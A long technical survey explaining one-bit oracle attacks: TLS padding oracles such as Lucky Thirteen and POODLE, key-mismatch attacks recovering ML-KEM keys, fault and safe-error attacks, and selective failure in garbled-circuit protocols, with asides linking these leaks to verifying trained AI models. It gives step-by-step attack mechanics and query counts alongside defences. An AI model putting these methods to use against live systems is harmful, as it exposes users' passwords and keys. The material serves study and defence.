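WTLS, a version of TLS for early mobile phones, came closest to a perfect oracle. It sent padding errors unencrypted and usually kept the session open afterwards, because phones had too little computing power to set up new sessions often. IPsec, which protects traffic between networks, silently discarded messages with bad padding and logged the error. Vaudenay thought that even the silence, or an auditor's reaction to the log, might give an attacker the one bit.

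TLS was harder to attack because it ended the session after any error. Vaudenay called this a "bomb oracle", which either answers yes or explodes. An attacker with a single session could still guess the last byte of a block with a 1 in 256 chance of being right, or the last two bytes with a 1 in 65,536 chance.

TLS also attached a message authentication code (MAC) to each message, a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. An attacker who alters a message cannot produce the matching tag, so the receiver should notice the change. But TLS computed the tag, then added the padding and encrypted everything together, so the receiver had to remove the padding before it could find the tag. Every forged message failed, as in Manger's attack on OAEP, but the attacker could tell from the reason for the failure whether the padding was valid.

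### Passwords in a mail program

Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues turned this into a working attack on TLS in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (2003). They had to deal with TLS ending the session after each error and encrypting its error messages. OpenSSL had also recently begun sending the same error message for bad padding and a bad tag.

The attack targeted Outlook Express, a Microsoft mail program that fetched mail from a server over TLS. The attacking machine was on the same local network and diverted the program's traffic through itself. The program sent the user name and password at the same place in every login message.

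The error messages were identical, but they arrived later when the padding was valid, because OpenSSL computed the tag only in that case. The team widened the gap by putting about 18,000 bytes of random data, the most that TLS allowed, in front of the two blocks used in the attack. Replies then took 21.57 milliseconds on average after invalid padding and 23.63 after valid padding. Individual reply times varied by nearly as much as this gap, so a single measurement could mislead. The attacker therefore repeated each guess until the accumulated times clearly indicated whether the padding was valid. Stopping at that point took a quarter to a fifth of the measurements that a fixed number per guess would have needed.

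Ending the session does not stop the attack, because the next session encrypts the same password. Each new session has a new key, which makes the old ciphertext useless, but what the attacker has learned about the password remains true. The attacker takes the new ciphertext of the password, tests one guess on it, loses the session and waits for another. The same problem would arise in an auditing environment that erased its memory after every check, if each check examined the same training data.

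By default, Outlook Express checked for mail every five minutes and logged in separately for each folder, so an account with five folders produced 60 sessions an hour. The program kept reconnecting despite the errors.

The team also relied on people choosing memorable passwords. For a dictionary of 712,786 eight-character words, trying the likeliest characters first took 31 guesses on average, assuming perfect answers. Identifying one word among that many takes at least 20 yes/no questions. The same method would take 1,028 guesses for eight random bytes. The table shows how many sessions the attacker needs when the answers come from noisy timings.

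| Type of secret | Chance of success | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary word | 50% | 166 |
| Dictionary word | 90% | 261 |
| Dictionary word | 99% | 380 |
| Eight random bytes | 50% | 4,239 |
| Eight random bytes | 99% | 11,335 |

Canvel and colleagues estimate that intercepting a password takes less than an hour. This assumes that the password is a dictionary word and that the mail program checks for mail every minute, which gives 300 sessions an hour. At the program's default setting, even the 166 sessions needed for a 50% chance of success would take almost three hours.

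The team also had to configure the server to offer only CBC, because Outlook Express preferred RC4, a different kind of cipher. The last few characters of a password sometimes shared a block with the tag, which changes in every session, so the attacker could not recover them. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Ramzan, 2003), a message to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces an assessment by Eric Rescorla, who later edited the TLS 1.3 standard. Rescorla considered the attack serious for automated programs that log in with passwords, but not for people logging in by hand, who would not reconnect hundreds of times. He also pointed out that the many errors the attack causes leave an obvious trace.

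### From milliseconds to less than a microsecond

OpenSSL's programmers responded by computing the tag even when the padding was bad. The standards for TLS 1.1 and 1.2 recommended the same, with servers treating a message with bad padding as if it had no padding. According to the standards, this left a small timing difference that was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

*Lucky Thirteen* (AlFardan and Paterson, 2013) showed that an attacker can exploit a small difference in how long a server takes to check a message. The difference comes from HMAC, which computes the message's tag by processing data in 64-byte chunks. It needs four steps for an input of up to 55 bytes and five for 56 to 119 bytes. The attacker sends a message that decrypts to exactly 64 bytes. The server removes the padding and a 20-byte tag, adds a 13-byte header, which gives the attack its name, and then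 computes the tag for comparison.

| End of the decrypted message | Bytes that HMAC processes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid padding, treated as none | 64 − 20 + 13 = 57 | 5 |
| One byte of valid padding | 64 − 1 − 20 + 13 = 56 | 5 |
| Two or more bytes of valid padding | 55 or fewer | 4 |

The server therefore replies slightly sooner if the altered message ends in at least two bytes of valid padding. The difference is one step, which takes less than a microsecond on a modern processor. Once the attacker can detect this difference, the rest of the attack proceeds much as Vaudenay described.

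Using this signal takes far more sessions than using the one from 2003. The attacker must guess two bytes at once, trying up to 65,536 combinations about 128 times each to overcome random network delays. That makes 2^23 sessions, or about 8.4 million, for one block. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that this would take 64 hours on a local network, but they did not run the full attack on TLS. When they already knew one byte, they recovered the byte next to it every time with 65,536 sessions.

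An attacker needs fewer sessions if only one byte of the target block is unknown. A malicious script in the victim's browser can arrange this by positioning a login cookie (the short text that a website uses to recognise a logged-in user), and it can open the sessions automatically. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that this version takes 8,192 sessions per byte. They also attacked DTLS, a relative of TLS for uses such as internet calls, and considered that attack fully practical because DTLS can continue after an error, which lets the attacker make every query within one session.

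Adding random delays to the server's replies did not help, because an attacker can average them out with more measurements. Another research group had independently noticed the same timing difference but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network. AlFardan and Paterson point out that Paterson and others had published a proof in 2011 that this part of TLS was secure. The proof was sound, but it assumed that an attacker could not tell why a decryption had failed, and real servers did not satisfy that assumption.

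### POODLE and the forced downgrade

The next attack did not need precise timing, because the attacker could force the browser to use an older protocol. Some servers handled new versions of TLS badly, so browsers retried failed connections with an earlier version. An attacker who controlled the network could make connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0. According to Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014), that version was nearly 18 years old, but nearly all browsers still supported it.

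Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) explain in a security advisory, *This POODLE Bites*, how the POODLE attack exploited SSL 3.0's loose padding rule. The last byte gave the length of the padding, but the other padding bytes could have any value, and the tag did not cover them. The attacker makes the final block all padding, then replaces it with a copy of the block that holds the secret. If the copy happens to decrypt to a block ending in the right length byte, the server strips off that block, finds the original message and tag intact, and accepts. Otherwise it almost certainly rejects the message. An acceptance gives the attacker one byte of the secret.

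As in the browser version of Lucky Thirteen, a script makes the victim's browser send requests that contain a login cookie. The attacker changes the length of the requested address so that each byte of the cookie in turn falls at the end of a block. Recovering each byte takes 256 requests on average, twice as many as in Vaudenay's attack, because the attacker cannot choose which value a request will test and some requests repeat earlier guesses. A 16-character cookie would take about 4,096 requests.

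Möller and colleagues saw no reasonable way to repair CBC within SSL 3.0 and recommended disabling the protocol. For sites that could not do so immediately, they proposed that browsers add a marker when they retry a connection with an older protocol version. An updated server that receives the marker can refuse the connection if it supports a newer version than the browser requests.

### Why better padding was not enough

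Vaudenay had already tried several repairs in 2002. Similar attacks worked against encrypting the message twice with CBC and against a newer chaining method that mixed a secret value into each step. The newer method's designers had proved it secure, but their proof had not considered an attacker with a padding oracle, who could use the server's answers to recover part of the secret key.

Black and Urtubia examined eight padding schemes and found that six leaked information if an attacker could tell valid padding from invalid, though some leaked much less than others. One common scheme adds a 1 bit and then as many 0 bits as needed, so a block is invalid only if it consists entirely of zeros. An attacker can use this only to test guesses at the whole block. That may be enough to recover the block if it contains a standard greeting or a header with few possible versions.

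Two of the schemes eliminated padding errors. In one, the sender pads with any byte value other than the message's last byte, and the receiver removes all the identical bytes at the end, which makes every possible block valid.

Black and Urtubia showed that even these schemes could be defeated with a different oracle, a hypothetical relay that decrypts messages, removes the padding and encrypts them again with a method that preserves their exact length. Anyone watching the outgoing traffic learns the length of each message without its padding. If the padding is a 1 bit followed by zeros, this length shows where the last 1 bit in the block is. The attacker flips that bit to 0 and sends the message again, and the new length shows where the next 1 bit is. A random 16-byte block contains about 64 1 bits, so the attack takes about 64 queries. Yes/no answers would require at least 128, but a length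 can take many values, so each answer can provide more information.

Designers could have removed this oracle too, but Black and Urtubia expected others to keep appearing. They argued that the real fault was malleability, since every attack relied on making predictable changes to the hidden message. Their solution was authenticated encryption, which lets the receiver reject any altered ciphertext before examining its content. In one version, the sender encrypts the padded message and then computes an authentication tag from the ciphertext. The receiver checks the tag first and, if it is wrong, discards the message without decrypting it.

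The server still gives a yes/no answer, but the attacker already knows what it will be because every altered ciphertext fails. By the formula for H(p), each answer therefore carries almost no information. An ordinary server can reject every altered ciphertext because honest senders have no reason to submit one.

The tag must depend on a secret key. Vaudenay considered putting an ordinary hash inside the encrypted message instead, but David Wagner found an attack on this scheme. Suppose an attacker can persuade the sender to add chosen text after a secret. The attacker guesses the secret, computes the hash that would fit the guess and includes it in that text. The attacker then cuts off the ciphertext after this hash, and the server accepts the shortened message only if the guess was right. Vaudenay had thought full authentication excessive until he learned of this attack.

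A server that decrypts a message and checks its padding before checking the tag brings the oracle back, even if the sender did everything correctly. Black and Urtubia cited one method combining encryption and authentication that was only about 6.5 percent slower than CBC alone, so speed was not a serious obstacle.

### What TLS 1.3 removed

Websites were slow to adopt authenticated encryption. TLS 1.2 was the first version to offer it, but AlFardan and Paterson cite a January 2013 survey of 200,000 websites in which only 11.4 percent supported TLS 1.2. According to *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), every cipher that remains in TLS 1.3 is a form of authenticated encryption, so a TLS 1.3 connection cannot use the old CBC method.

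The RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) announced the publication of the revised standard in July 2026. The new standard makes the TLS 1.2 specification obsolete but still includes requirements for programs that use TLS 1.2. A server that offers CBC to older clients through TLS 1.2 still depends on its programmers to hide the timing difference. Outside TLS, a program that uses CBC without a tag and reveals its padding errors is as vulnerable as the systems Vaudenay described.

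## Recovering long-term keys from lattice-based encryption

Bleichenbacher's and Vaudenay's attacks use yes/no answers to recover only one message at a time, but the same kind of answer can reveal the private key in lattice-based encryption. About 1,800 answers from an unprotected server are enough, and the attacker can then decrypt every past or future message sent to that key without another query.

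Cryptographers designed lattice-based encryption to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA if they were large enough. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) specifies the US government's version, ML-KEM. Like RSA in older versions of TLS, it lets two strangers agree on a key for a faster cipher. ML-KEM is a revised form of Kyber, and most published attacks use the older name.

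### Small numbers and rounding

The private key is a list of small whole numbers, called coefficients. ML-KEM-768, the middle of three versions, has 768 of them, each between −2 and 2. The public key is a set of linear equations in these numbers, with all arithmetic mod 3329, and each equation contains a small error.

Suppose a toy key has only two coefficients, 1 and −2. The owner picks the multipliers 812 and 1459 and computes 812 × 1 + 1459 × (−2) = −2106, which is 1223 mod 3329. The owner adds a little noise, here 1, and publishes 812, 1459 and 1224. School algebra would be enough to solve the equations if they were exact, but nobody knows a practical method for solving them with noise and hundreds of unknowns.

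To encrypt one bit, a sender combines published equations into a new one. The sender leaves its constant term unchanged to send a 0, or adds 1665, about half of 3329, to send a 1. In the toy example, a sender who reuses the published equation sends 1224 for a 0 and 2889 for a 1. The owner works out the exact constant, 1223, and subtracts it, which leaves 1 or 1666. The owner reads results from 833 to 2496 as a 1 and all others as a 0, which rounds away the noise. A real ML-KEM ciphertext carries 256 bits this way.

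### A question about one coefficient

This decryption step does not force the sender to use a real noisy equation. In *A Systematic Approach and Analysis of Key Mismatch Attacks*, Qin, Cheng and colleagues describe a ciphertext that is almost all zeros. Their example uses Kyber1024, whose key coefficients have the same five possible values. The attacker sets one multiplier to 104 and one constant to 832. The owner subtracts 104 times a single key coefficient from 832 and rounds the result to a bit. Since 832 is just below the boundary, the bit is 1 if the coefficient is negative and 0 otherwise.

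Three other constants separate the values that remain:

| Constant sent | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 832 (always first) | 1040 → 1 | 936 → 1 | 832 → 0 | 728 → 0 | 624 → 0 |
| 728 (if the first bit was 1) | 936 → 1 | 832 → 0 | | | |
| 936 (if the first bit was 0) | | | 936 → 1 | 832 → 0 | 728 → 0 |
| 1040 (if still undecided) | | | | 936 → 1 | 832 → 0 |

The owner uses the decrypted message to compute the shared key and does not return the decrypted bit. The other 255 bits always round to 0, because 104 times a coefficient is never more than 208. The message therefore has only two possible values, so the attacker can compute the shared key for one and check whether the owner's key matches. Cryptographers call this a key-mismatch attack. The owner acts as a plaintext-checking oracle, which reveals whether a given ciphertext decrypts to a given message. The attacker can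 test the other coefficients in turn by moving the 104 to different positions.

### How many questions a key needs

ML-KEM-768 generates each coefficient from four random bits, adding two and subtracting two. The values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 therefore have probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. A good strategy spends the fewest questions on the likeliest values. The attacker could first ask whether the coefficient is 0 or 1. If so, a second question settles which. If not, the attacker asks whether it is −1, and needs a third question only to tell −2 from 2. The average is

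(14 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 16 = 2.125

questions, or 1,632 for 768 coefficients.

Qin and colleagues proved that an attack that recovers the coefficients one at a time needs at least 1,632 questions on average to find the whole key. To need fewer, an attacker would have to ask about several coefficients at once. Even then the minimum average is about 1,560, because each coefficient holds 2.03 bits of information and each answer gives at most one bit. A later attack by Shao, Liu and Zhou asks about several pairs of coefficients in parallel.

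The attack in the table falls slightly short of 2.125, because rounding only shows which side of a boundary a number is on. The attacker can ask whether a coefficient is negative, but not whether it is 0 or 1. The sequence in the table takes two questions for −2, −1 and 0 and three for 1 and 2, which averages 2.3125, or 1,776 for a whole Kyber768 key. In tests on 1,000 random keys, Qin and colleagues measured an average of 1,777. They made the same comparison for other lattice schemes that competed to become the NIST standard:

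| Scheme | Lower bound | Qin and colleagues, measured | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber768 | 1,632 | 1,777 | 1,855 |
| Kyber1024 | 2,176 | 2,368 | 2,475 |
| LightSaber | 1,412 | 1,476 | 2,048 |
| Frodo640 | 18,227 | 18,360 | 65,536 |

The earlier attack on Frodo640 needed more than three times as many queries as the scheme's lower bound, so its query count was as poor a guide to safety as Bleichenbacher's million queries. For Kyber768, each answer gives about 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of one. All these figures are for versions of the schemes without their normal protection.

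### From reaction attacks to reused keys

The idea is much older than Kyber. *Reaction Attacks Against Several Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Hall, Goldberg and Schneier, 1999) showed how to learn secrets by watching whether a key's owner accepts a message. The attack recovered the private key in early lattice schemes, but only single messages in McEliece's system, which uses error-correcting codes.

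In one of those schemes, the owner multiplies each number in the ciphertext by the matching number in the key and adds up the results. If the total is within 0.25 of a whole number, the decrypted bit is 0. Otherwise it is 1. The attacker sends a ciphertext with only one non-zero number, so that the total depends on only one number in the key, and attaches a checksum that is correct only if the bit is 0. The owner's acceptance or rejection reveals the bit.

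Suppose the isolated key number is 0.7, which is 0.10110… in binary. Multiplying it by ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives 0.35, 0.7, 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6, and only 2.8 is within a quarter of a whole number. Each answer shows whether two neighbouring binary digits of the key number are the same (within a quarter) or different. The digit before the point is 0, so the pattern "different, different, different, same, different" gives 0.10110. Recovering these five digits takes five answers, the theoretical minimum.

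The attacker can prepare almost all these queries in advance, and needs earlier answers only to find out which key numbers are negative. Refusing any ciphertext with a single non-zero number would not stop the attack, because, as Hall and colleagues pointed out, the attacker could spread the same test over several numbers. The same year, *Reaction Attacks Against the NTRU Public Key Cryptosystem* (Hoffstein and Silverman, 1999) adapted the method to NTRU, another lattice scheme, and proposed ways to detect and block it.

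The problem returned when cryptographers began designing lattice-based key exchanges for the internet. In 2016 Scott Fluhrer described an attack on a party that uses the same key in many sessions. According to *Complete Attack on RLWE Key Exchange with reused keys, without Signal Leakage* (Ding, Fluhrer and RV, 2017), this first attack worked only on a design by Chris Peikert and its variants. In these designs, the two parties compute nearly equal numbers and take the shared key from the most significant bits.

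In *Leakage of Signal function with reused keys in RLWE key exchange*, Ding, Alsayigh and colleagues (2016) attacked another design using the hint that one party sends to help the other round correctly. The 2017 attack used only whether the two parties' keys matched, so it worked without the hint. Ding, Fluhrer and RV concluded from it that every key exchange of this family was vulnerable if a party reused its key, except those built to withstand chosen ciphertexts.

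### The re-encryption check

Bindel, Stebila and Veitch (2021), in *Improved attacks against key reuse in learning with errors key exchange*, describe two common defences. One mixes several secret values directly into the shared key. ML-KEM uses the other, the Fujisaki-Okamoto transform, in which the receiver recomputes every ciphertext that arrives:

1. The sender picks a random 256-bit message and hashes it together with a fingerprint of the public key. The result supplies the shared key and a seed for all the random numbers used in encryption.
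2. The sender encrypts the message with those random numbers. For a given public key, each message therefore has exactly one valid ciphertext.
3. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext and hashes the result in the same way, which gives the same seed if the sender was honest.
4. The receiver encrypts the decrypted message again and compares the new ciphertext with the one that arrived.
5. If they match, the receiver uses the shared key. Otherwise it uses an unrelated, random-looking key, which is a form of implicit rejection.

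The attacker's nearly empty ciphertext decrypts either to all zeros or to a 1 followed by zeros. Honest encryption of either message produces a ciphertext full of random-looking numbers, so the comparison fails whatever the coefficient is, and the attacker learns nothing from the rejection.

An attacker can still send honestly generated ciphertexts, but already knows what they contain, so the only thing left to learn is whether the noise is large enough to make decryption fail. A failure would reveal something about the key, but NIST puts its probability at about 2^−165 for ML-KEM-768.

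Authenticated encryption gives CBC similar protection, but it needs a secret key that both sides already share, and ML-KEM's purpose is to create one. Re-encryption works without a shared key because the receiver can check the whole ciphertext using only the public key and the decrypted message. The closest equivalent in training verification would be to restrict verifiers to approved questions.

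The check is usually the slowest part of decryption, and Qin and colleagues mention many attempts to design key exchanges without it. NIST forbids using ML-KEM's inner encryption scheme on its own, and requires programs to destroy the result of the comparison and never output it in any form.

### Measuring the answer from outside

The receiver must decrypt a ciphertext before rejecting it, and a chip's power use depends on the numbers it is processing. In 2020 Ravi and colleagues showed that an attacker with physical access to a device could use such signals to tell which of two messages it had decrypted. As Qin and colleagues describe the method, the attacker averages about 50 measurements for each message, then checks which average a new measurement resembles more. This restores the plaintext-checking oracle even though the device rejects every query. Ravi's attack needed 2,560 queries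 for an early version of Kyber512, and Qin and colleagues calculated that better-chosen queries would reduce this to about 1,183.

Attackers have also adapted the method to HQC, an encryption scheme that uses error-correcting codes. In *OT-PCA* (2026), the attacker searches for error patterns that make decryption fail about half the time and keeps only those with H(p) above 0.999. Each answer then gives the attacker almost a full bit of information, as long as they read the signal correctly.

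The comparison in step 4 can leak as well. Ranney, Makaram and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification*, measured the power chips used during this step. The attacker slightly alters an honest ciphertext, and the device rejects the result whatever it decrypts to. If it still decrypts to the original message, the recomputed ciphertext differs from the altered one in only a few places. If not, the two differ almost everywhere, and the chip uses noticeably more power.

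Each measurement gives the attacker an inequality that the private key must satisfy. With an existing solver, 6,000 inequalities are enough to recover a whole ML-KEM-512 key if the attacker classifies every measurement correctly, and up to 8,000 if 90 percent are correct. Below about 80 percent, the team counts an attack as unsuccessful. They tried the comparison on a microcontroller and on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured:

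| Comparison step | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Microcontroller, no protection | 94.8% |
| FPGA, 32 bits at a time | 62.9% |
| FPGA, 128 bits at a time | 99.1% |
| FPGA, 512 bits at a time | 100.0% |
| FPGA, comparing hashes of the ciphertexts | 94.7% |
| FPGA, values split into 4 random shares | 97.9% |
| FPGA, values split into 6 random shares | 98.5% |

Faster circuits leaked more because they compared more bits at once, which made the difference in power use larger. Splitting each value into random shares should hide this difference, but the FPGA processed the shares in parallel and their leakage combined. The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the team ran the comparison step in isolation and a complete device would produce more noise. A real attacker would also need physical access and a device that kept responding under the same key.

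Ranney and colleagues consider limits on key reuse a stronger defence than random delays or dummy operations. If a device replaces its key after a small number of decryptions, the attacker never collects enough answers about any one key to recover it. A prover cannot similarly replace a trained model's weights between checks. Even for keys, the limit has to be far below the number of queries needed for full recovery. Qin and colleagues warn that reusing an unprotected key fewer times than their lower bound is still dangerous, because the bound is only an average and a partly known key is much easier to break by other means.

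## Faults and cross-checks that leak through a refusal to answer

An attacker with physical access to a device can send it an ordinary input instead of a malformed ciphertext and disturb the calculation, for example by briefly disrupting the chip's clock signal. In 1997 Boneh and colleagues showed that such faults could break RSA, because a wrong output can reveal the key. The natural defence is to check every result and release nothing if it is wrong. The attacker then never sees a wrong output, but still sees whether the device releases anything.

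Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, showed that whether a device answers or refuses after a fault can reveal the key bit by bit. Cryptographers call their method a safe-error attack because it relies on errors that sometimes leave the output unchanged. If an error is harmless for only one value of a key bit, a correct answer after the fault reveals that bit.

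### A fault in a multiplication that may not count

An RSA chip decrypts a number c by raising it to the private exponent d. It goes through the binary digits of d from left to right, squaring the running result at every digit and also multiplying by c if the digit is 1. Anyone measuring the chip's power use could spot the extra multiplications, so some designers make the chip multiply every time and discard the product if the digit is 0.

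Suppose the modulus is 51, the public exponent is 3 and the private exponent is 11, or 1011 in binary. The chip receives the number 7. Without a fault, it computes 31, checks that 31^3 mod 51 is 7, and releases 31. The last column shows what happens if a fault adds 1 to the product in that row.

| Digit of d | After squaring | After multiplying by 7 | Product | Outcome after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
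| 1 | 1 | 7 | kept | 37, withheld |
| 0 | 49 | 37 | discarded | 31, released |
| 1 | 4 | 28 | kept | 22, withheld |
| 1 | 19 | 31 | kept | 32, withheld |

The attacker runs the decryption four times and disturbs a different multiplication each time. A withheld output means the bit is 1, and a released output means it is 0. If the outputs are withheld, released, withheld and withheld, the private exponent is 1011. The attacker doesn't need to look at any output and can plan all the faults in advance. If every fault lands as intended, a 2,048-bit exponent takes 2,048 runs. Unlike Bleichenbacher's attack, this one recovers the key itself.

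This is the simplest form of the attack. The original version put the error in memory, which required more precise timing and aim, and the error was harmless only if the chip later overwrote it. Joye and Yen (2003) recommended computing powers with the Montgomery ladder, which performs the same operations for every key digit without dummy multiplications. They also gave a variant that resists the memory version of the attack.

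### Learning from the results that survive

Statistical ineffective fault attacks rely on ineffective faults, which leave the result unchanged, and do not need a discarded product. In *SIFA*, Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues (2018) attacked chips that encrypt every message twice with AES and release the ciphertext only if the two results match. The attacker disturbs one of the two encryptions, so a released ciphertext shows that the fault was ineffective.

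Whether a fault changes anything often depends on the data. *Divided We Stand, United We Fall* (Saha, Bag and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit element that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Flipping one input changes the output only if the other input is 1.

Suppose a fault turns each 1 in a two-bit value into a 0 half the time and never alters a 0. The value 00 always stays unchanged, 01 and 10 stay unchanged half the time, and 11 stays unchanged a quarter of the time. All four values are equally common before the fault, but 00 accounts for 44 percent of the released ciphertexts and the value 11 for only 11 percent.

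The attacker cannot see these values inside the chip, but can use the imbalance to test guesses about the key. In AES, the attacker guesses four bytes of the last round key and uses them to work backwards from the released ciphertexts to the disturbed byte. A wrong guess gives values spread almost evenly, while the right guess gives the lopsided distribution.

Dobraunig and colleagues disturbed the clock with cheap equipment while running about 20 encryptions a second. They took between one minute and two hours to collect enough ciphertexts to find four key bytes.

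| Device | Disturbed encryptions | Released ciphertexts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit chip (ATXmega 128D4), software | about 1,300 | 5 |
| 8-bit chip (ATXmega 256A3), software | about 1,000 | 220 |
| Same chip, built-in AES hardware | about 800 | 550 |
| 32-bit chip (STM32F3), software | about 130,000 | 22,000 |

On the first chip, only about one fault in 256 left the result unchanged, so each released ciphertext revealed a lot about the disturbed byte. On the built-in AES hardware, about 69 percent of the attempts had no effect, and each released ciphertext revealed much less.

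The attacker must be able to disturb many encryptions of different messages under the same key. The fault must also leave some values unchanged more often than others, but the attacker need not know which. The attacker learns nothing if the fault always flips the same bits, because the check always catches it, or if the fault replaces the value with a random one, because every value then passes equally often. Attempts that miss the target also pass the check, which makes the pattern harder to see. Vafaei, Zarei and colleagues consider this noise the bottleneck of the method (*Statistical Effective Fault Attacks*).

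The attacker must also read the released ciphertexts, so this is not a pure one-bit oracle attack. Saha and colleagues describe a related method, the fault template attack, in which the attacker needs to know only whether each output was correct. The attacker first records on a similar device which faults change the output for which data, then compares the target's behaviour with these records.

### Removing the check

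*Infective Computation and Dummy Rounds* (Gierlichs, Schmidt and Tunstall, 2012) argues that the check itself is the problem, because it reveals to the attacker whether a fault succeeded. The paper proposes an approach similar to implicit rejection, in which the chip always returns an output but spreads any error through the calculation until the output is useless.

Dobraunig and colleagues defeated an extension of this design by encrypting each message once with a fault and once without, then comparing the outputs themselves. The chip also performed dummy rounds to make the fault harder to aim, but these only increased the number of disturbed encryptions the attack needed, to about 6,500 with 11 dummy rounds and about 46,000 with 66.

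Saha and colleagues describe two other options for designers. The chip can correct errors in small parts of the calculation before they spread, or its circuits can ensure that every fault changes the output. In the second case the chip withholds its answer after every fault, so the refusal, as with authenticated encryption, no longer depends on the secret. But Saha and colleagues broke examples of both by measuring the chip's power use while it handled the errors.

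A device could also disable itself after a set number of faults. Dobraunig and colleagues thought this could be effective where a device can count faults reliably, but few cheap devices can. An unstable power supply also causes faults, so the device might disable itself in normal use. And an attacker who sees from the power use that the chip is about to record a fault can cut the power first.

### Two machines that check each other

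Two parties who distrust each other's machines could each compute the result and release it only if both machines agree, as Cankaya proposes for AI verification. Neither party can then pass off a false result. But one party could program its machine to give the right result if the other party's secret is below some threshold and a wrong result otherwise. Whether the machines agree then reveals whether the secret is below the threshold, as in a safe-error attack but without a physical fault.

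The same leak can occur even if neither machine sees the other side's secret. Suppose two parties, Alice and Bob, hold private inputs x and y and want to compute some function f(x, y), such as the number of customers they have in common. Yao's garbled circuits, from 1986, let them do so without showing each other their inputs:

1. Alice writes f as a circuit of simple gates. For every wire she picks two random labels, one standing for 0 and the other for 1.
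2. She encrypts each gate so that a pair of input labels unlocks only the matching output label.
3. She sends Bob the encrypted gates and the labels for her own input. Bob obtains the labels for his input by oblivious transfer, which gives him one label from each pair without showing Alice which one he took.
4. Bob works through the circuit. He sees one label on each wire but doesn't know whether it stands for 0 or 1. A table from Alice translates the final labels into the result.

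This protects both parties if they follow the instructions, but Bob cannot tell whether Alice's encrypted gates really compute f. Alice can send many copies and let Bob open some to check them. In the Fairplay system, Bob opened all but one of m copies, so Alice could get a false circuit past him with probability 1/m. *Efficiency Tradeoffs for Malicious Two-Party Computation* (Mohassel and Franklin, 2006) found that she could still cheat by swapping two labels during the oblivious transfer. Bob would then compute with one of his input bits flipped and not notice.

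Full protection also slowed the calculation by several orders of magnitude, according to *Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols* (Huang, Katz and Evans, 2012). Mohassel and Franklin therefore suggested a weaker standard that lets a cheating party learn a few extra bits. Their dual-execution protocol runs the calculation twice, with Alice preparing the circuit the first time and Bob the second, and then checks whether the two outputs match.

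Huang and colleagues filled in the protocol's missing details, proved that it leaks at most one bit per run, and built it. On dual-core computers, two of their three test problems took only slightly longer than a single unprotected run.

The final comparison must reveal only whether the outputs match. If Alice and Bob exchanged hashes of their output labels, Alice could find Bob's result by hashing the labels for each possible result, since she chose both labels for every wire in her circuit. They therefore use a separate protocol that tells them only whether the hashes are equal. If Bob finds a broken gate, he continues with random values instead of complaining, so Alice cannot learn where his calculation failed.

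### One extra bit per run

Alice can still make the test depend on Bob's input. For example, she can replace the label for 1 on Bob's third input bit with a useless label. If the bit is 0, Bob never receives the useless label and the test passes. If it is 1, his calculation breaks down and the test fails.

This is a selective failure attack, in which one party causes a failure that occurs only for some values of the other's secret. It can arise whenever one party prepares material that the other must combine with a secret. Alice could also build a circuit for a different function g, so that the test shows whether g(x, y) equals f(x, y). Or she could use one input in the first execution and another in the second.

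The proof by Huang and colleagues covers all these strategies. It compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted helper who collects both inputs, computes f(x, y) and answers one yes/no question from the cheater. A cheater can achieve nothing in the real protocol that they couldn't also achieve with this helper. An honest party therefore never accepts a false result, and a cheater learns at most one bit per run beyond the result.

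The proof allows the cheat to ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether Bob's DNA contains a particular gene, and even to choose it after seeing the result. The cheat can also take the result and stop, so the proof doesn't guarantee that both parties get it. The proof doesn't fully cover the software the team built, which used faster building blocks than the proof assumes, and it excludes side channels such as timing.

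The extra bits add up over repeated runs. If Bob keeps using the same input, one of 1,024 possible values, Alice can identify it in ten runs. Huang and colleagues warn against running any secure computation many times on the same secret. Even if the protocol has no extra leak, a party can change its own input each time to learn more from the results.

In 2013, Huang, Katz and Evans stopped the extra bit from leaking by having each party prepare many circuits for the other to check, which brings back some of the work that dual execution had avoided.

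### Counting the failures

Every failed test shows Bob that Alice cheated, because honest runs always match. Cheating is therefore risky, as Huang and colleagues' own analysis shows, although they write in one passage that a cheat can always learn the extra bit without any risk. A question that splits Bob's possible inputs in half gives Alice a full bit but has a 50 percent chance of exposing her. Her chance of asking ten such questions without a failure is 1 in 1,024. By contrast, a verifier who puts a well-chosen but permitted question to an ordinary one-bit oracle leaves no sign of an attack, because the answer looks like any other.

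Alice can lower the risk by making the test fail for only one of the 1,024 values. She then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being exposed, but a passed test gives her only about 0.001 of a bit of information. If she can repeat the protocol with a different value each time, she will learn Bob's input from the first failed test, after about 512 runs on average. Punishing the first failure therefore protects Bob only if he also limits the number of runs.

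If Bob stops at the first failure in a series of r runs, that failure can come in any of the r runs or not at all, which makes r + 1 possible patterns. By the counting rule for yes/no answers, the two limits together therefore let Alice learn at most log2(r + 1) bits beyond the intended results.

| Runs allowed | No penalty | Stop at third failure | Stop at first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 7.5 bits | 3.5 bits |
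| 100 | 100 bits | 17.3 bits | 6.7 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 27.3 bits | 10.0 bits |

Stopping at the first failure would protect a 256-bit key for any realistic number of runs, but not a hyperparameter with eight plausible values. Alice could find the hyperparameter in at most seven runs by testing one value at a time.

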